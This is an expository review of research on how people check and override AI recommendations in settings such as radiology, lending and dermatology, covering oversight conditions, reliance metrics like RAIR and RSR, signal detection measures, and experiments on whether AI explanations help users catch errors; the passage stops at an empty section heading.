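# Human verification and correction of AI suggestions in joint decision-making

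## What does it take to verify and correct an AI suggestion?

In joint decision-making, human verification and correction means that a person checks an AI system's recommendation and replaces it if it is wrong. Radiologists do this with software that reads scans, bank staff with credit scores, and judges with estimates of who will reoffend. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) describes an AI-advised decision as one in which an AI system recommends an answer for a particular case, possibly with an explanation, and a person makes the final choice. Organisations tend to justify this arrangement as a safeguard, and European Union law requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. Whether the safeguard works depends on the person catching wrong recommendations without discarding right ones.

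The usual proposal for helping people verify and correct AI suggestions is transparency, which means giving users information about the system or its outputs. Much of the research concerns explanations, which show why the system gave a recommendation or what supports it. Following a single wrong recommendation through the steps needed to correct it makes it clearer how much such information can help.

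### One missed bleed

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from emergency medicine. A hospital uses an AI tool to analyse CT scans of the head for acute bleeding. The tool highlights suspect regions and gives a probability of haemorrhage. A radiologist reads the image and makes the diagnosis. Suppose the tool misses a small bleed, highlights nothing and reports a probability of 3%.

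To correct an AI suggestion, the radiologist must first notice that something may be wrong. A cue has to reach her in time, and she has to spot it and interpret it correctly. The cue might be a faint bright area on two slices of the scan, a line in the referral about blood-thinning drugs, or a notice that the developers never trained the tool on images from this type of scanner. Any of these can be stored in a different computer system, and she can overlook them when she has a long queue of patients or dismiss them as unimportant.

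If she does become suspicious, she has to verify whether this particular recommendation is correct. Knowing that the tool is usually right is not enough. She can go through the scan slice by slice, compare it with an older one or call a colleague. The time and mental effort this takes is the verification cost. Fok and Weld argue that explanations improve decisions only as far as they make this check possible.

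Checking an AI tool's suggestion may not settle whether it is right. A bright area on a scan could be blood or a harmless calcification, and the doctor has to judge whether her own reading or the tool's is more likely to be correct. If she is too quick to override the tool when it finds no bleeding, she will put healthy patients through treatment they do not need.

To act on her judgement, she also needs permission to change the report, time to do it, and colleagues who will take the change seriously. *Human oversight of AI*, an article in the psychology magazine In-Mind, describes a hypothetical hospital where doctors review treatment plans from a tool called DocBot. If the doctors have no authority to change DocBot's decisions, their review gives patients no real way to contest a plan, though it may still lead patients to trust the plan more.

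Overreliance means following advice that should be rejected, as when a radiologist signs off a scan as clear because an AI tool did not flag a small bleed. Underreliance means rejecting or ignoring advice that should be followed, such as a correct warning of a bleed. Researchers on automation also distinguish errors of commission from errors of omission. A person commits the first by acting on a wrong recommendation, such as a flag on a bleed that does not exist, and the second by missing something the system did not flag, as with the small bleed. Automation bias, the tendency to favour an automated system's output over other evidence, can produce either error. The difference matters for transparency because a highlighted region gives the radiologist something to inspect, whereas a tool that has found nothing often gives her nothing to look at.

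All of these terms describe what people do. Trust is an attitude, and people's behaviour doesn't always match it. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a customer who may distrust a bank adviser and still decide that following the advice is the best option.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) assume that the main purpose of oversight is to reduce risk. They hold that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if she has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

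Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. With a factory robot, this may require a stop button. With a tool that assesses university applicants, it may be enough that the admissions committee can disregard the output. Sterz and colleagues exclude "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work or an objection that the organisation ignores by default.

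Epistemic access means knowing enough about the decision situation to tell what the system is doing, what could go wrong and which action would prevent it, though the person may be unsure about much else. Self-control is the ability to decide on a course of action and follow it through. Severe lack of sleep can remove it, and so can a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders. A person has fitting intentions for the role if she wants to reduce risks and gives due weight to other interests. Someone who cannot be bothered to check fails this condition, as does a racist who uses an oversight post to override high rankings for applicants of colour.

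According to Sterz and colleagues, a person is morally responsible for an outcome if she has causal power, epistemic access and self-control, and effective oversight consists of this responsibility plus fitting intentions. On this account, a hospital cannot make a radiologist morally responsible for a missed bleed just by having her sign the report. If she had no means of knowing about the bleed, or no power to change the diagnosis, the responsibility lies elsewhere. *Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment on drone oversight, found that people see their own position in a similar way. Participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those with one and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a crash. These findings concern how responsible people feel and don't show how well they catch errors.

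Transparency mainly helps with epistemic access. Sterz and colleagues identify sixteen factors that help or hinder oversight and the conditions each one affects. They link explanations of outputs, and readable presentation of inputs and outputs, only to epistemic access. In their analysis, training can support all four conditions, motivation supports all except causal power, and time pressure damages both causal power and epistemic access. These links are the researchers' own judgements, illustrated with earlier studies, but the reasoning is hard to fault. An explanation cannot give the radiologist permission to change a report or keep her alert. Her epistemic access also depends partly on medical knowledge that no display can supply on the spot.

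A workshop study supports the same conclusion. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked experts in computer science and psychology to check how an AI system had graded student tests. In each session, participants had 20 minutes to check 82 answers, or about 15 seconds an answer. They often tried to check every test and found this ineffective and frustrating. Afterwards they said they needed a clear role, insight into the AI's capabilities and decision process, a meaningful contribution to the work, and contact with other overseers and with the AI. Of these needs, only insight into the AI is clearly about transparency. The study had only four groups of three and recorded what participants experienced and wanted, so it cannot show that meeting these needs would lead them to catch more grading mistakes.

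Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave "sufficient" knowledge and "fitting" intentions vague, because the requirements for an insulin pump differ from those for a hiring tool. As a result, the four conditions help diagnose why oversight failed but do not predict how many errors a given person will catch.

### People, tools and organisations

Gaube and colleagues build on the four conditions but shift the focus from the single overseer to the arrangement around her. Their 2026 framework treats oversight as a loop in which people monitor the system, assess the risk, decide whether to act, and intervene. Monitoring draws on epistemic access, and intervention draws on causal power.

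Whether the loop works depends on human, technical and organisational factors. Human factors include the radiologist's knowledge, skill and motivation. Technical factors include the tool's reliability, the screen design, and the explanations and uncertainty estimates shown. Organisational factors include how much time the hospital allows for review and how it divides responsibility among staff. In the example, a senior radiologist audits diagnoses and a clinical safety officer watches for drift, a gradual decline in the tool's performance. They may discover a pattern of missed bleeds that no one could see in a single scan, which would be too late for the first patients but may protect later ones. Gaube and colleagues state that transparency, one of the technical factors, guarantees neither real understanding nor reliable intervention.

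They also distinguish three increasingly demanding levels of effective oversight. The first is handover, in which the person takes control when the AI fails or reaches the limits of its competence. For example, a radiologist reads a scan unaided when the tool cannot process it. Error detection is harder because the tool has produced a plausible answer and she has to recognise that it is wrong. Synergy requires her to override wrong answers and leave right ones alone often enough that she and the tool together do better than either would alone, which researchers call complementary performance.

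An organisation can succeed at a lower level and fail at a higher one. For example, a radiologist who distrusts every output will detect many of the tool's errors but add many of her own. Any claim that oversight is effective should therefore specify the level. The EU's data protection supervisor says human involvement must have a tangible, positive effect on outcomes (EDPS, 2025), a standard that applies at any level. The framework has not yet been tested against that standard. Gaube and colleagues tried out their planning template on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnostics, but they were testing whether it was usable and did not count errors. In the hiring case, the template exposed a risk that two overseers would each leave the work to the other.

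### Counting corrections

To find out whether people correct an AI system well, researchers need to know what they would have decided without it. Suppose that a radiologist and the tool both say "no bleed", and both are right. Her agreement might reflect good judgement about the advice, or she might have reached the same answer anyway. Schemmer and colleagues therefore ask people for a first answer, show them the AI's recommendation and let them revise. They count only the cases in which the first answer and the recommendation differ, which gives two measures:

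- Relative AI reliance (RAIR): among cases where the person was first wrong and the AI right, the share in which the person switched to the AI's answer.
- Relative self-reliance (RSR): among cases where the person was first right and the AI wrong, the share in which the person kept the right answer.

In an invented example, radiologists judge 100 head scans as "bleed" or "no bleed", first alone and then with an AI tool's answer in view. Alone they are right on 70, and the tool is right on 80. The hospital tries two screen designs, A and B. The last two columns give the number of correct final answers under each.

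| First answer | AI answer | Scans | Correct with design A | Correct with design B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Wrong | Right | 20 | 8 | 16 |
| Right | Wrong | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| All | | 100 | 76 | 80 |

With design A, RAIR is 8 out of 20 (40%) and RSR is 8 out of 10 (80%). With design B, RAIR rises to 80% and RSR falls to 40%. Accuracy rises from 76% to 80%, so a hospital that looked only at accuracy would choose B. But with B, the radiologists give up their correct answer in six of the ten cases where they were right and the tool was wrong, up from two with A. B is still more accurate because there are twice as many cases where the tool could correct the radiologists as cases where it could mislead them. However, the pair does no better than the tool alone. Radiologists who always knew when to switch would get 90 scans right.

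*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) experimentally compared a single combined recommendation with separate advice for each type of input. The separate advice changed how appropriately people relied on the AI overall and reduced how often they overrode wrong advice.

Equal accuracy can also result from opposite behaviour. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical AI that is right 70% of the time. With one kind of help, people follow only 30% of its recommendations, all of them correct. They override every wrong recommendation but also many right ones. With another kind of help, people follow 90% of recommendations and override only correct ones, so they catch none of the AI's errors. Final accuracy is 60% in both cases.

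RAIR and RSR are also limited because they require people to give an answer before seeing the AI's recommendation. Schoeffer and colleagues note that in many workplaces nobody records such an answer, and that people who have committed to a first answer may cling to it. An experiment that asks for one can therefore make people look more stubborn than they would be at work.

Studies also disagree about what to count. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of such measures, found thirteen studies that measured overreliance, eight that measured underreliance, ten that used RAIR and nine that used RSR. The choice of measure affects the result. With design A, radiologists end up agreeing with the tool on 12 of its 20 errors, which looks like overreliance in 60% of cases, but in ten of those twelve they had made the same mistake before they saw the advice. Studies also use different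 terms for the same outcome. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) shows that when the person and the AI are both wrong at first and the person ends up right, one tradition calls this appropriate reliance and another calls it beneficial underreliance, while RAIR and RSR leave it out.

### Good policy, wrong answer

The grading so far has depended on how each case turned out, so following a right recommendation counts as appropriate reliance and following a wrong one counts as overreliance. Fok and Weld call this outcome-graded reliance and consider it a poor standard. In their example, two loan applications have identical details, and the AI gives both the same recommendation. The loan officer follows it both times, but one borrower repays and the other defaults. Judging by outcome means the officer relied on the AI appropriately once and inappropriately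 once, although nothing available at the time distinguished the applications.

Their alternative is strategy-graded reliance, in which a person relies appropriately if she accepts the AI's recommendation when she should expect the AI to do better than she would, and rejects it otherwise. If a tool is right on 95% of scans and a radiologist is right on 85%, she should follow the tool when she has no further information about a scan. Doing so will still lead to about five wrong answers over 100 scans, which count as overreliance under outcome grading but not under strategy grading.

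Fok and Weld observe that a policy based only on past accuracy can never produce complementary performance, because the person always follows whichever party has the better record. She can do better by also considering the features of the case and what the AI recommends. For example, experienced photographers let the camera set the exposure but override it in snow, where they know it errs. Similarly, if a tool almost never raises false alarms, its user can accept the positive findings and scrutinise the negative ones.

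People can learn to recognise an AI's errors only if the errors follow a pattern. Schemmer and colleagues call such errors systematic and distinguish them from random ones. If all errors were random, people would do best to follow the AI always or never, depending on whether the AI or the person was better on average, so a human checker would correct nothing.

Judging people by their strategy is fairer to them than judging them by the outcome, but they can meet this standard without checking anything. A radiologist who accepts every suggestion from a 95% accurate tool may have a sound strategy, but she catches none of the tool's errors. The standard also requires a good estimate of who is more likely to be right in each case. Fok and Weld concede that if people misjudge their own accuracy relative to the AI's, the team's performance may drop. They prefer to judge a team by its overall performance,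 because even perfect reliance does not ensure good decisions. In one of their examples, an AI classifies images with only 10% accuracy, but people can see at once whether it is right. Two people, who are 80% and 50% accurate alone, accept every right answer and otherwise classify the image themselves. Their reliance is nearly perfect when judged by outcome, but one reaches 82% accuracy and the other only 55%.

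### Telling errors apart and being ready to override

RAIR and RSR measure what people did but don't show why. A radiologist with a high RSR may be good at spotting wrong advice, or she may just ignore most advice. Signal detection theory, a psychological account of how people pick out a signal from background noise, separates these possibilities. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) apply it to oversight in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, treating an error in the AI's output as the signal. Sensitivity is how well a person can detect errors, and response bias is how readily the person reports an error at a given strength of evidence.

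We can picture a radiologist as feeling some degree of suspicion about each AI recommendation and overriding it when her suspicion passes a threshold. Wrong recommendations arouse more suspicion on average, but some right ones arouse more than some wrong ones. If she lowers the threshold, she catches more errors but also overturns more right recommendations. To catch more errors without overturning more right recommendations, she has to get better at telling the two apart.

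*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing how well people work with AI, gives the standard formulas. H is the share of errors that the person corrects, and FA is the share of right answers that she wrongly changes:

d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(FA)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Sensitivity, d′, is 0 when a person overrides right and wrong advice equally often. The threshold, c, is negative when she overrides readily and positive when she is reluctant to.

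When the person and the AI disagree, H equals RSR and FA equals 100% minus RAIR. In the invented example, design A has an H of 80% and an FA of 60%, which gives a d′ of 0.59 and a c of −0.55. Design B has an H of 40% and an FA of 20%, which gives the same d′ but a c of +0.55. With design B, the radiologists are less willing to contradict the tool but no better at recognising its errors. Accuracy rose because the tool is right more often than they are.

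*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) warns that evaluations based on accuracy or agreement miss shifts of this kind. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) makes a similar distinction using payoffs. It compares people with an ideally rational decision-maker on the same task, and separates the payoff they lose by following the AI too much or too little from the payoff they lose by failing to tell cases apart.

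The distinction can change how we interpret an experiment. Schemmer and colleagues asked people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from an AI designed to be wrong half the time. In the group that saw advice without explanations, RSR was 71.87%, and the researchers took this as a sign that participants could recognise wrong advice. But RAIR was only 29.59%. So when participants disagreed with the AI, they switched to its answer about 30% of the time when it was right and about 28% of the time when it was wrong. These rates suggest that they could hardly tell right advice from wrong and mostly kept their first answers.

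Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, found somewhat better results across ten datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions, on tasks from skin-cancer diagnosis to spotting deepfakes. When people and the AI disagreed, people adopted the AI's answer in 34% of cases where it was right and resisted it in 80% of cases where it was wrong. Those averages correspond to a low d′, about 0.4, and a strong general tendency to reject advice. Berger and colleagues conclude that people were too poor at telling right advice from wrong and also took too little of it. The balance between these two problems varied by task. On fake hotel reviews, the AI was 87% accurate and people were close to chance at 51%, so they could have improved a good deal just by accepting more advice.

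A warning to "be more critical of the AI" may therefore do harm if it lowers the threshold without changing sensitivity. Schoeffer and colleagues show that people who cannot tell right advice from wrong can expect to be right only 58% of the time if they follow 70% of the recommendations of a 70% accurate AI. They would do better to follow all of them.

The right threshold for overriding the AI depends on how often it errs and on what is at stake. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* calculates it by multiplying the odds that an answer is right by a ratio of stakes. The numerator is the gain from leaving a right answer alone plus the loss from changing it, and the denominator is the gain from catching an error plus the loss from missing it. With a 95% accurate tool, the odds are 19 to 1. If both kinds of mistake matter equally, the radiologist should override only when her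 evidence is at least 19 times as likely on a scan the tool got wrong as on one it got right. If missing an error matters 19 times as much as changing a right answer, she should override as soon as the evidence favours an error at all.

Rare errors also make a checker's ability hard to measure. A 95% accurate tool makes about five mistakes in 100 scans. A radiologist who catches all five has an H of 100%, for which d′ is infinite, but missing one lowers H to 80%. The standard remedy is to add half a case to the hits and one case to the tool's errors, which turns five out of five into 92%, but the estimate still rests on five scans. A hospital with a more accurate tool therefore has to review more scans to measure how well its radiologists catch the tool's mistakes.

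## Do explanations help people catch AI errors?

The argument for showing people an AI system's reasons is that they can often recognise a bad reason faster than they can work out the right answer. Suppose a tool reports a bleed on a head scan and highlights a bright streak. A radiologist who knows that patients can produce such streaks by moving during the scan can reject the finding at once. If the tool had reported only "bleed, 91%", she would have had to search the scan for what had triggered the report. She can catch such errors even if she is no more accurate than the tool overall, as long as she can recognise a bad reason.

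The argument that explanations help people catch AI errors depends on wrong recommendations coming with visibly worse reasons than right ones. If they do, explanations help a radiologist tell wrong recommendations from right ones. If they don't, explanations may make the tool more convincing, so that she overrides it less often whether it is right or wrong. To find out which happens, researchers have to report results separately for cases where the AI was right and where it was wrong.

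### What the user sees

Feature-importance explanations show how much each piece of information raised or lowered a prediction. A loan officer might see that an applicant's predicted risk of default is 30%, against an average of 10%, and that missed payments account for 14 of the extra 20 points and low income for 6. A widely used method called SHAP calculates these figures by adding the pieces of information one at a time, measuring how much each changes the prediction, and averaging the changes over every possible order. Suppose the model would predict 22% from the missed payments alone and 14% from income alone. Missed payments then add 12 points if they come first and 16 if they come second, which averages 14. Income adds 4 points if it comes first and 8 if it comes second, which averages 6. The shares always add up to the gap between the prediction and the average, whether the prediction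 is right or wrong.

A heat map colours the regions of an image that contributed most to the prediction. On a photograph of a mole, it might colour an uneven border red. Similar tools highlight individual words in text.

Example-based explanations show earlier cases that resemble the new one. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) used a version that retrieved similar images with the same label as the AI's prediction. If the AI wrongly called a mole a melanoma, the user saw it next to similar images labelled melanoma.

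A language model can also give reasons in ordinary sentences, for example that a mole's two halves differ in shape and that this suggests melanoma. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, in *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (2024), caution that the model produces both its recommendation and its rationale by generating likely text. The rationale is a plausible case for the answer but may not reflect how the model reached it.

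### Early experiments

Many early experiments paired people with an AI that was much more accurate than they were, so participants could improve just by following it more often. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2021) therefore used an AI about as accurate as its participants, who judged whether reviews were positive or negative, or answered questions from the US law school admission test. People working with the AI did better than either did alone, but explanations did not increase this gain. Participants who saw explanations were more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong.

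Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested whether explanations would protect clinicians from a biased AI model. They gave 457 hospital clinicians in the United States written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, and asked how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were in each. For some cases, the clinicians also saw an AI model's predictions. Half saw only the predictions, and half also saw explanations in the form of heat maps on the chest X-ray. The researchers deliberately biased some of the models. One tended to diagnose pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over.

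Clinicians were right 73.0% of the time without AI. An unbiased model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without explanations and by 4.4 with them. A biased model lowered it by 11.3 points without explanations and by 9.1 with them. The explanations were heat maps showing which parts of the X-ray the model was using. These could in principle have helped clinicians notice the bias, but they reduced the loss by only about two points, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

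### A field experiment with written rationales

Language models made it easy to attach a fluent argument to every recommendation. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues tested the effect of such arguments on real work at MIT Solve, a platform that funds social-impact projects through annual competitions. In the 2024 health equity competition, 228 evaluators decided whether each of 48 submissions was good enough to advance to the next round. Seventy-two were experts with ties to MIT Solve, such as staff, sponsors and reviewers, and the other 156 were screeners from the wider community.

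The researchers randomly assigned each evaluator to two of three conditions: no AI help, a pass-or-fail recommendation on the submission from the language model GPT-4, and that recommendation with a written rationale. The evaluators made 3,002 decisions.

The reported findings changed as the researchers revised their paper. The 2024 draft was mainly about how often people followed the AI. Evaluators with AI help failed submissions 9 percentage points more often than those without. On subjective criteria, they followed recommendations with a rationale 12 points more often than those without one. Evaluators who made more mouse clicks when GPT-4 failed a submission on objective grounds were more likely to override the AI, especially if they had a rationale. The draft treats this as a sign of closer scrutiny. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Future of Decision-Making*, a summary of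 this draft, called recommendations with rationales "particularly effective" because evaluators followed them more, but that is a benefit only if the recommendations were good.

Later versions addressed that question. *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) describes the latest draft, which compares the evaluators' decisions with those of an independent expert panel. By this standard, recommendations improved decisions when given alone but not when accompanied by rationales, even though evaluators followed those with rationales more often. Evaluators were especially likely to follow a rationale for rejection, and they turned down more submissions that the panel would have advanced. The researchers conclude that rationales reduced "productive overrides", in which a person correctly rejects a flawed recommendation, because evaluators read persuasive text instead of checking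 the submission themselves.

An intermediate version, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), reported a more favourable result: evaluators in both AI conditions did better than those working alone. It is therefore unclear whether a recommendation with a rationale is better than no AI. In both later versions, however, adding a rationale increased compliance but did not improve decisions compared with a recommendation alone.

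The result depends on expert opinion as the standard of quality, and a project that the panel liked might still have failed. The size of the rationales' effect is also unclear. Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a consultancy's account of the latest draft, reports that evaluators agreed with GPT-4 about 75% of the time in both AI conditions and 54% of the time when they did not see its advice. If those figures are right, the recommendation alone accounts for most of the shift towards the AI, and the rationale mainly changed which recommendations people followed.

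### Moles, prices and overconfident prose

Xu and colleagues ran a similar comparison on a task with known answers, in which 623 members of the public judged whether photographs of skin showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. Every participant judged 12 images with and without help from an AI that was right on ten and wrong on two. One group saw only the AI's prediction and its confidence. The other groups also saw a heat map, similar images, or an explanation written by a version of GPT-4 that can process images. The table shows the change in accuracy with AI help, in percentage points.

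| Shown to participants | AI right | AI wrong | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Plus heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Plus similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Plus written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The explanations that helped most when the AI was right also did the most harm when it was wrong. This pattern is consistent with participants becoming less willing to override the AI, and these figures show no sign that they became better at telling right predictions from wrong ones. Xu and colleagues found that wrong advice reduced accuracy significantly more when it came with a written explanation than when participants saw only the prediction (p = .035).

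Compared with showing the prediction alone, written explanations raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 6.5 when the AI was wrong. If those effects stayed the same at other levels of AI accuracy, written explanations would raise overall accuracy whenever the AI was right more than about 58% of the time, but they would still make its errors harder to catch. Across all groups, participants' accuracy rose from 69.7% without AI to 75.8% with it, but they would have scored 83.3% by accepting every prediction.

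Another experiment gives weaker evidence for the same conclusion. SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026) describes studies by Ruth Cohen, Sarit Kraus and colleagues in which people caught 16.2% of the AI's mistakes when they saw a fluent explanation and 37.5% when they saw only the model's estimate of how likely its answer was to be right. The first version of the researchers' paper called this a "persuasion paradox", but they dropped the phrase in a revision posted in August 2026. The revision reports that the differences in error recovery across the four kinds of support they tested narrowly missed statistical significance (p = .055), and it concludes that no single kind works best everywhere.

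Feature-importance explanations may both help and hinder people in catching AI errors. In *Unveiling the hidden layer* (2026), Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues asked 200 people online to classify prices with AI advice, and showed some of them which features lay behind each recommendation. They counted how often people gave up a right first answer for wrong advice, which lowers relative self-reliance (RSR). Explanations made the AI seem more transparent, and this was directly associated with fewer such mistakes. But participants who found the AI more transparent also thought it more competent and held it more responsible for the outcome, and both beliefs were associated with more mistakes. The researchers found no comparable effects on how often people corrected a wrong first answer by following right advice. They assigned explanations at random but could only measure trust and feelings of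 responsibility, so the links between those attitudes and the mistakes are correlations.

### Why bad reasons convince people

Some researchers think that people take the presence of an explanation as a sign that the AI is competent. *To Trust or to Think* (2021), drawing on Bansal and colleagues, argues that people form a general view of how good the AI is rather than evaluate each explanation's content. The dermatology experiment supports this. Three dermatologists rated the explanations for correctness and informativeness. When the AI was right, the advantage of written explanations over heat maps and similar images was most noticeable among the poorly rated explanations. MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* adds that non-experts found explanations more convincing when they were vague or generic. Readers who weighed the content carefully should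 have found such explanations less convincing.

Even people who weigh an explanation's content can mistake a coherent explanation for a correct one. In the 2025 version of their paper, Lane and colleagues report that evaluators agreed with GPT-4 more when its rationale was persuasive and consistent across the judging criteria. Such a rationale can still support the wrong decision.

One of the AI's errors in the dermatology experiment shows how this happens. The AI wrongly labelled an unusual-looking but benign mole a melanoma, and the language model explaining the prediction wrote that one half of the mole did not match the other. Asymmetry is a recognised warning sign of melanoma, but benign moles of this type can be asymmetrical too. Checking the explanation against the photograph would not have exposed the error unless the reader also knew how often benign moles look like that. Xu and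 colleagues found that the written explanations rarely contained invented signs and more often cited ambiguous ones that were only partly present or hard to see.

Explanations may also persuade by agreeing with what the reader already believes. A radiologist who half suspects a bleed may take a heat map over the same spot as confirmation and stop looking for another cause. The evidence for this is more indirect. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026), 121 people chose between three AI advisers on everyday moral dilemmas, such as whether to accept a promotion that would leave less time for family. The most popular choice, at 40%, was an adviser that reasoned from the participant's own values but recommended the option those values counted against. People evidently respond to the reasons separately from the conclusion, and reasons they share can draw them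 to advice they might otherwise have avoided. But the dilemmas had no correct answers, so the experiment cannot show that people miss errors this way.

Finally, people may not use the explanation to check anything. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), eye tracking showed that participants who received explanations looked more at the explanation and less at the shift plan they were deciding about, apparently reading the explanation instead of checking the plan. They said they valued the explanations, but the explanations did not significantly change how many suggestions they accepted or how confident they felt.

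Some people prefer not to see an AI's explanation. In Alex Chan's study of loan decisions, described by the Harvard Business School AI Institute, people were happy to use an AI's predictions but less willing to look at the reasons for them when fairness conflicted with their financial interest. Reading an explanation may also save no work. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* describes a reading-comprehension experiment in which checking the AI's summary and explanation was as hard as doing the exercise, and participants accepted the AI's answer.

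### The defence of explanations

Defenders of explanations object that many of these experiments tested lay people on unfamiliar tasks, where they could not be expected to recognize a bad explanation. Xu and colleagues also tested 153 primary care physicians on a harder task, naming the skin disease. Wrong advice with written explanations did not mislead the physicians as it had misled the public. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports that written explanations also brought the physicians' confidence more into line with their accuracy. But their accuracy rose by 17.7 points with written explanations and by 25.8 with the prediction alone, a difference that was not statistically significant.

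Results from lay people therefore do exaggerate the danger to some professionals, as the objection holds, but this doesn't show that explanations help professionals catch errors. Biased models misled the clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' study whether or not they saw heat maps. In the 2024 draft of the MIT Solve study, the AI's advice affected experts and non-experts similarly.

Hullman and colleagues (2025) argue that an experiment can show that people decide badly only if it gives participants enough information to define the best decision. If participants cannot know how accurate the AI is, for example, it is hard to say how far they should have trusted it. This is a good reason to be careful about calling participants biased or irrational, but it matters less for a comparison between randomly assigned groups. If people who saw an explanation caught fewer errors than people who did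 not, the explanation made them worse at checking the AI, even if their trust in it was reasonable.

Some experiments do find that explanations help. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), had 101 US radiologists diagnose 20 real cases each from a short description and at least one scan. One group worked without AI. The other three saw GPT-4's advice as either a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a single diagnosis (p = .040). Those who saw the list of five were not significantly more accurate than those without AI.

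Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct the model's errors, but asking GPT-4 to reason step by step also changed its answers. Its diagnoses were right in 80% of cases with step-by-step reasoning and 75% with the single-diagnosis format. Following the more accurate advice could raise a radiologist's accuracy by up to five points, which could explain much of the 7.2-point advantage. After the researchers adjusted for the radiologists' experience and other characteristics, the advantage was no longer significant at the usual 5% level (p = .081). The experiment is good evidence that the step-by-step format can lead to better diagnoses. To find out whether the reasoning itself helps people catch errors, researchers would have to attach different explanations to identical recommendations.

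These GPT-4 experiments used a model that current ones far outperform. Better models make fewer errors, but that is no reason to expect that people will find it easier to reject a fluent argument for a wrong answer.

Another defence of explanations is that they have uses beyond catching individual errors. An auditor might look at the heat maps for 500 scans and discover that many of them centre on a label that one hospital prints in the corner. She has more time than the radiologist, can compare the AI's answers with confirmed diagnoses, and is looking for a pattern that a single scan would not reveal. The experiments above tested people deciding individual cases, so they do not count against this use. They also do not settle whether people learn from explanations over time. But learning requires people to engage with the reasons, and the nurse-scheduling and loan studies give reason to doubt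 that they will do so unprompted.

Explanations can also help people contest decisions about themselves. SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026) describes how a mobile operator refused an Austrian woman a contract worth ten euros a month because of an automated credit assessment. In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that people in her position must be told what procedure and principles were actually applied, clearly enough to understand which of their data were used and how. They have an advantage over most checkers because they know their own history, so they can dispute an explanation that mentions a debt they never had. The explanation helps them less if the data are accurate but the model drew the wrong conclusion from them. The article cites work by three researchers in Germany showing that the most popular explanation methods cannot, for mathematical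 reasons, reveal whether a decision was wrong. For example, the SHAP figures for the loan applicant add up equally well for a good prediction and a bad one.

There is weaker evidence that explanations make decisions fairer by exposing an AI's reliance on characteristics such as gender. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues tested this with an AI system that had processed 134,436 biographies and predicted whether each person was a teacher or a professor. Participants read biographies and chose whether to override the AI. Some saw explanations that highlighted job-related words, such as "research" or "schools", while others saw explanations that highlighted gendered words, such as "he" or "she". According to Texas McCombs' *When Should Humans Override AI?*, participants who saw the gendered words overrode the AI 4.5 percentage points more often because they suspected bias, but their overrides were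 no more accurate.

ScienceBlog's *AI Decision Explanations May Not Improve Human Oversight, Study Finds* adds that neither kind of explanation made participants more accurate than people who saw none. Those who saw job-related words often assumed that the AI was free of gender bias and overrode it less. That assumption was unsafe because a model can ignore the word "she" and still treat women differently if other words in their biographies, such as the name of a women's college, are associated with gender.

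## When is checking an answer easier than working it out?

An explanation can describe how an AI system reached its answer without giving anyone a way to tell whether the answer is right. Fok and Weld believe this accounts for most of the disappointing experiments. They argue that an explanation contributes to complementary performance only to the extent that it lets the person verify the AI's recommendation.

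Researchers have often aimed instead for faithful explanations, which accurately reflect how the model reached its output. Fok and Weld consider faithfulness largely irrelevant to a single decision. People often solve a puzzle by intuition and then construct an argument for the answer. The argument is unfaithful because it does not describe how they found the answer, but anyone who can follow it can use it to confirm that the answer is right. A list of the thousands of numerical weights in a lending model would be completely faithful, but a loan officer could not use it to find out whether an applicant will repay. Fok and Weld accept that faithful explanations may still help people learn over time what an AI system is good at.

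### Routes and certificates

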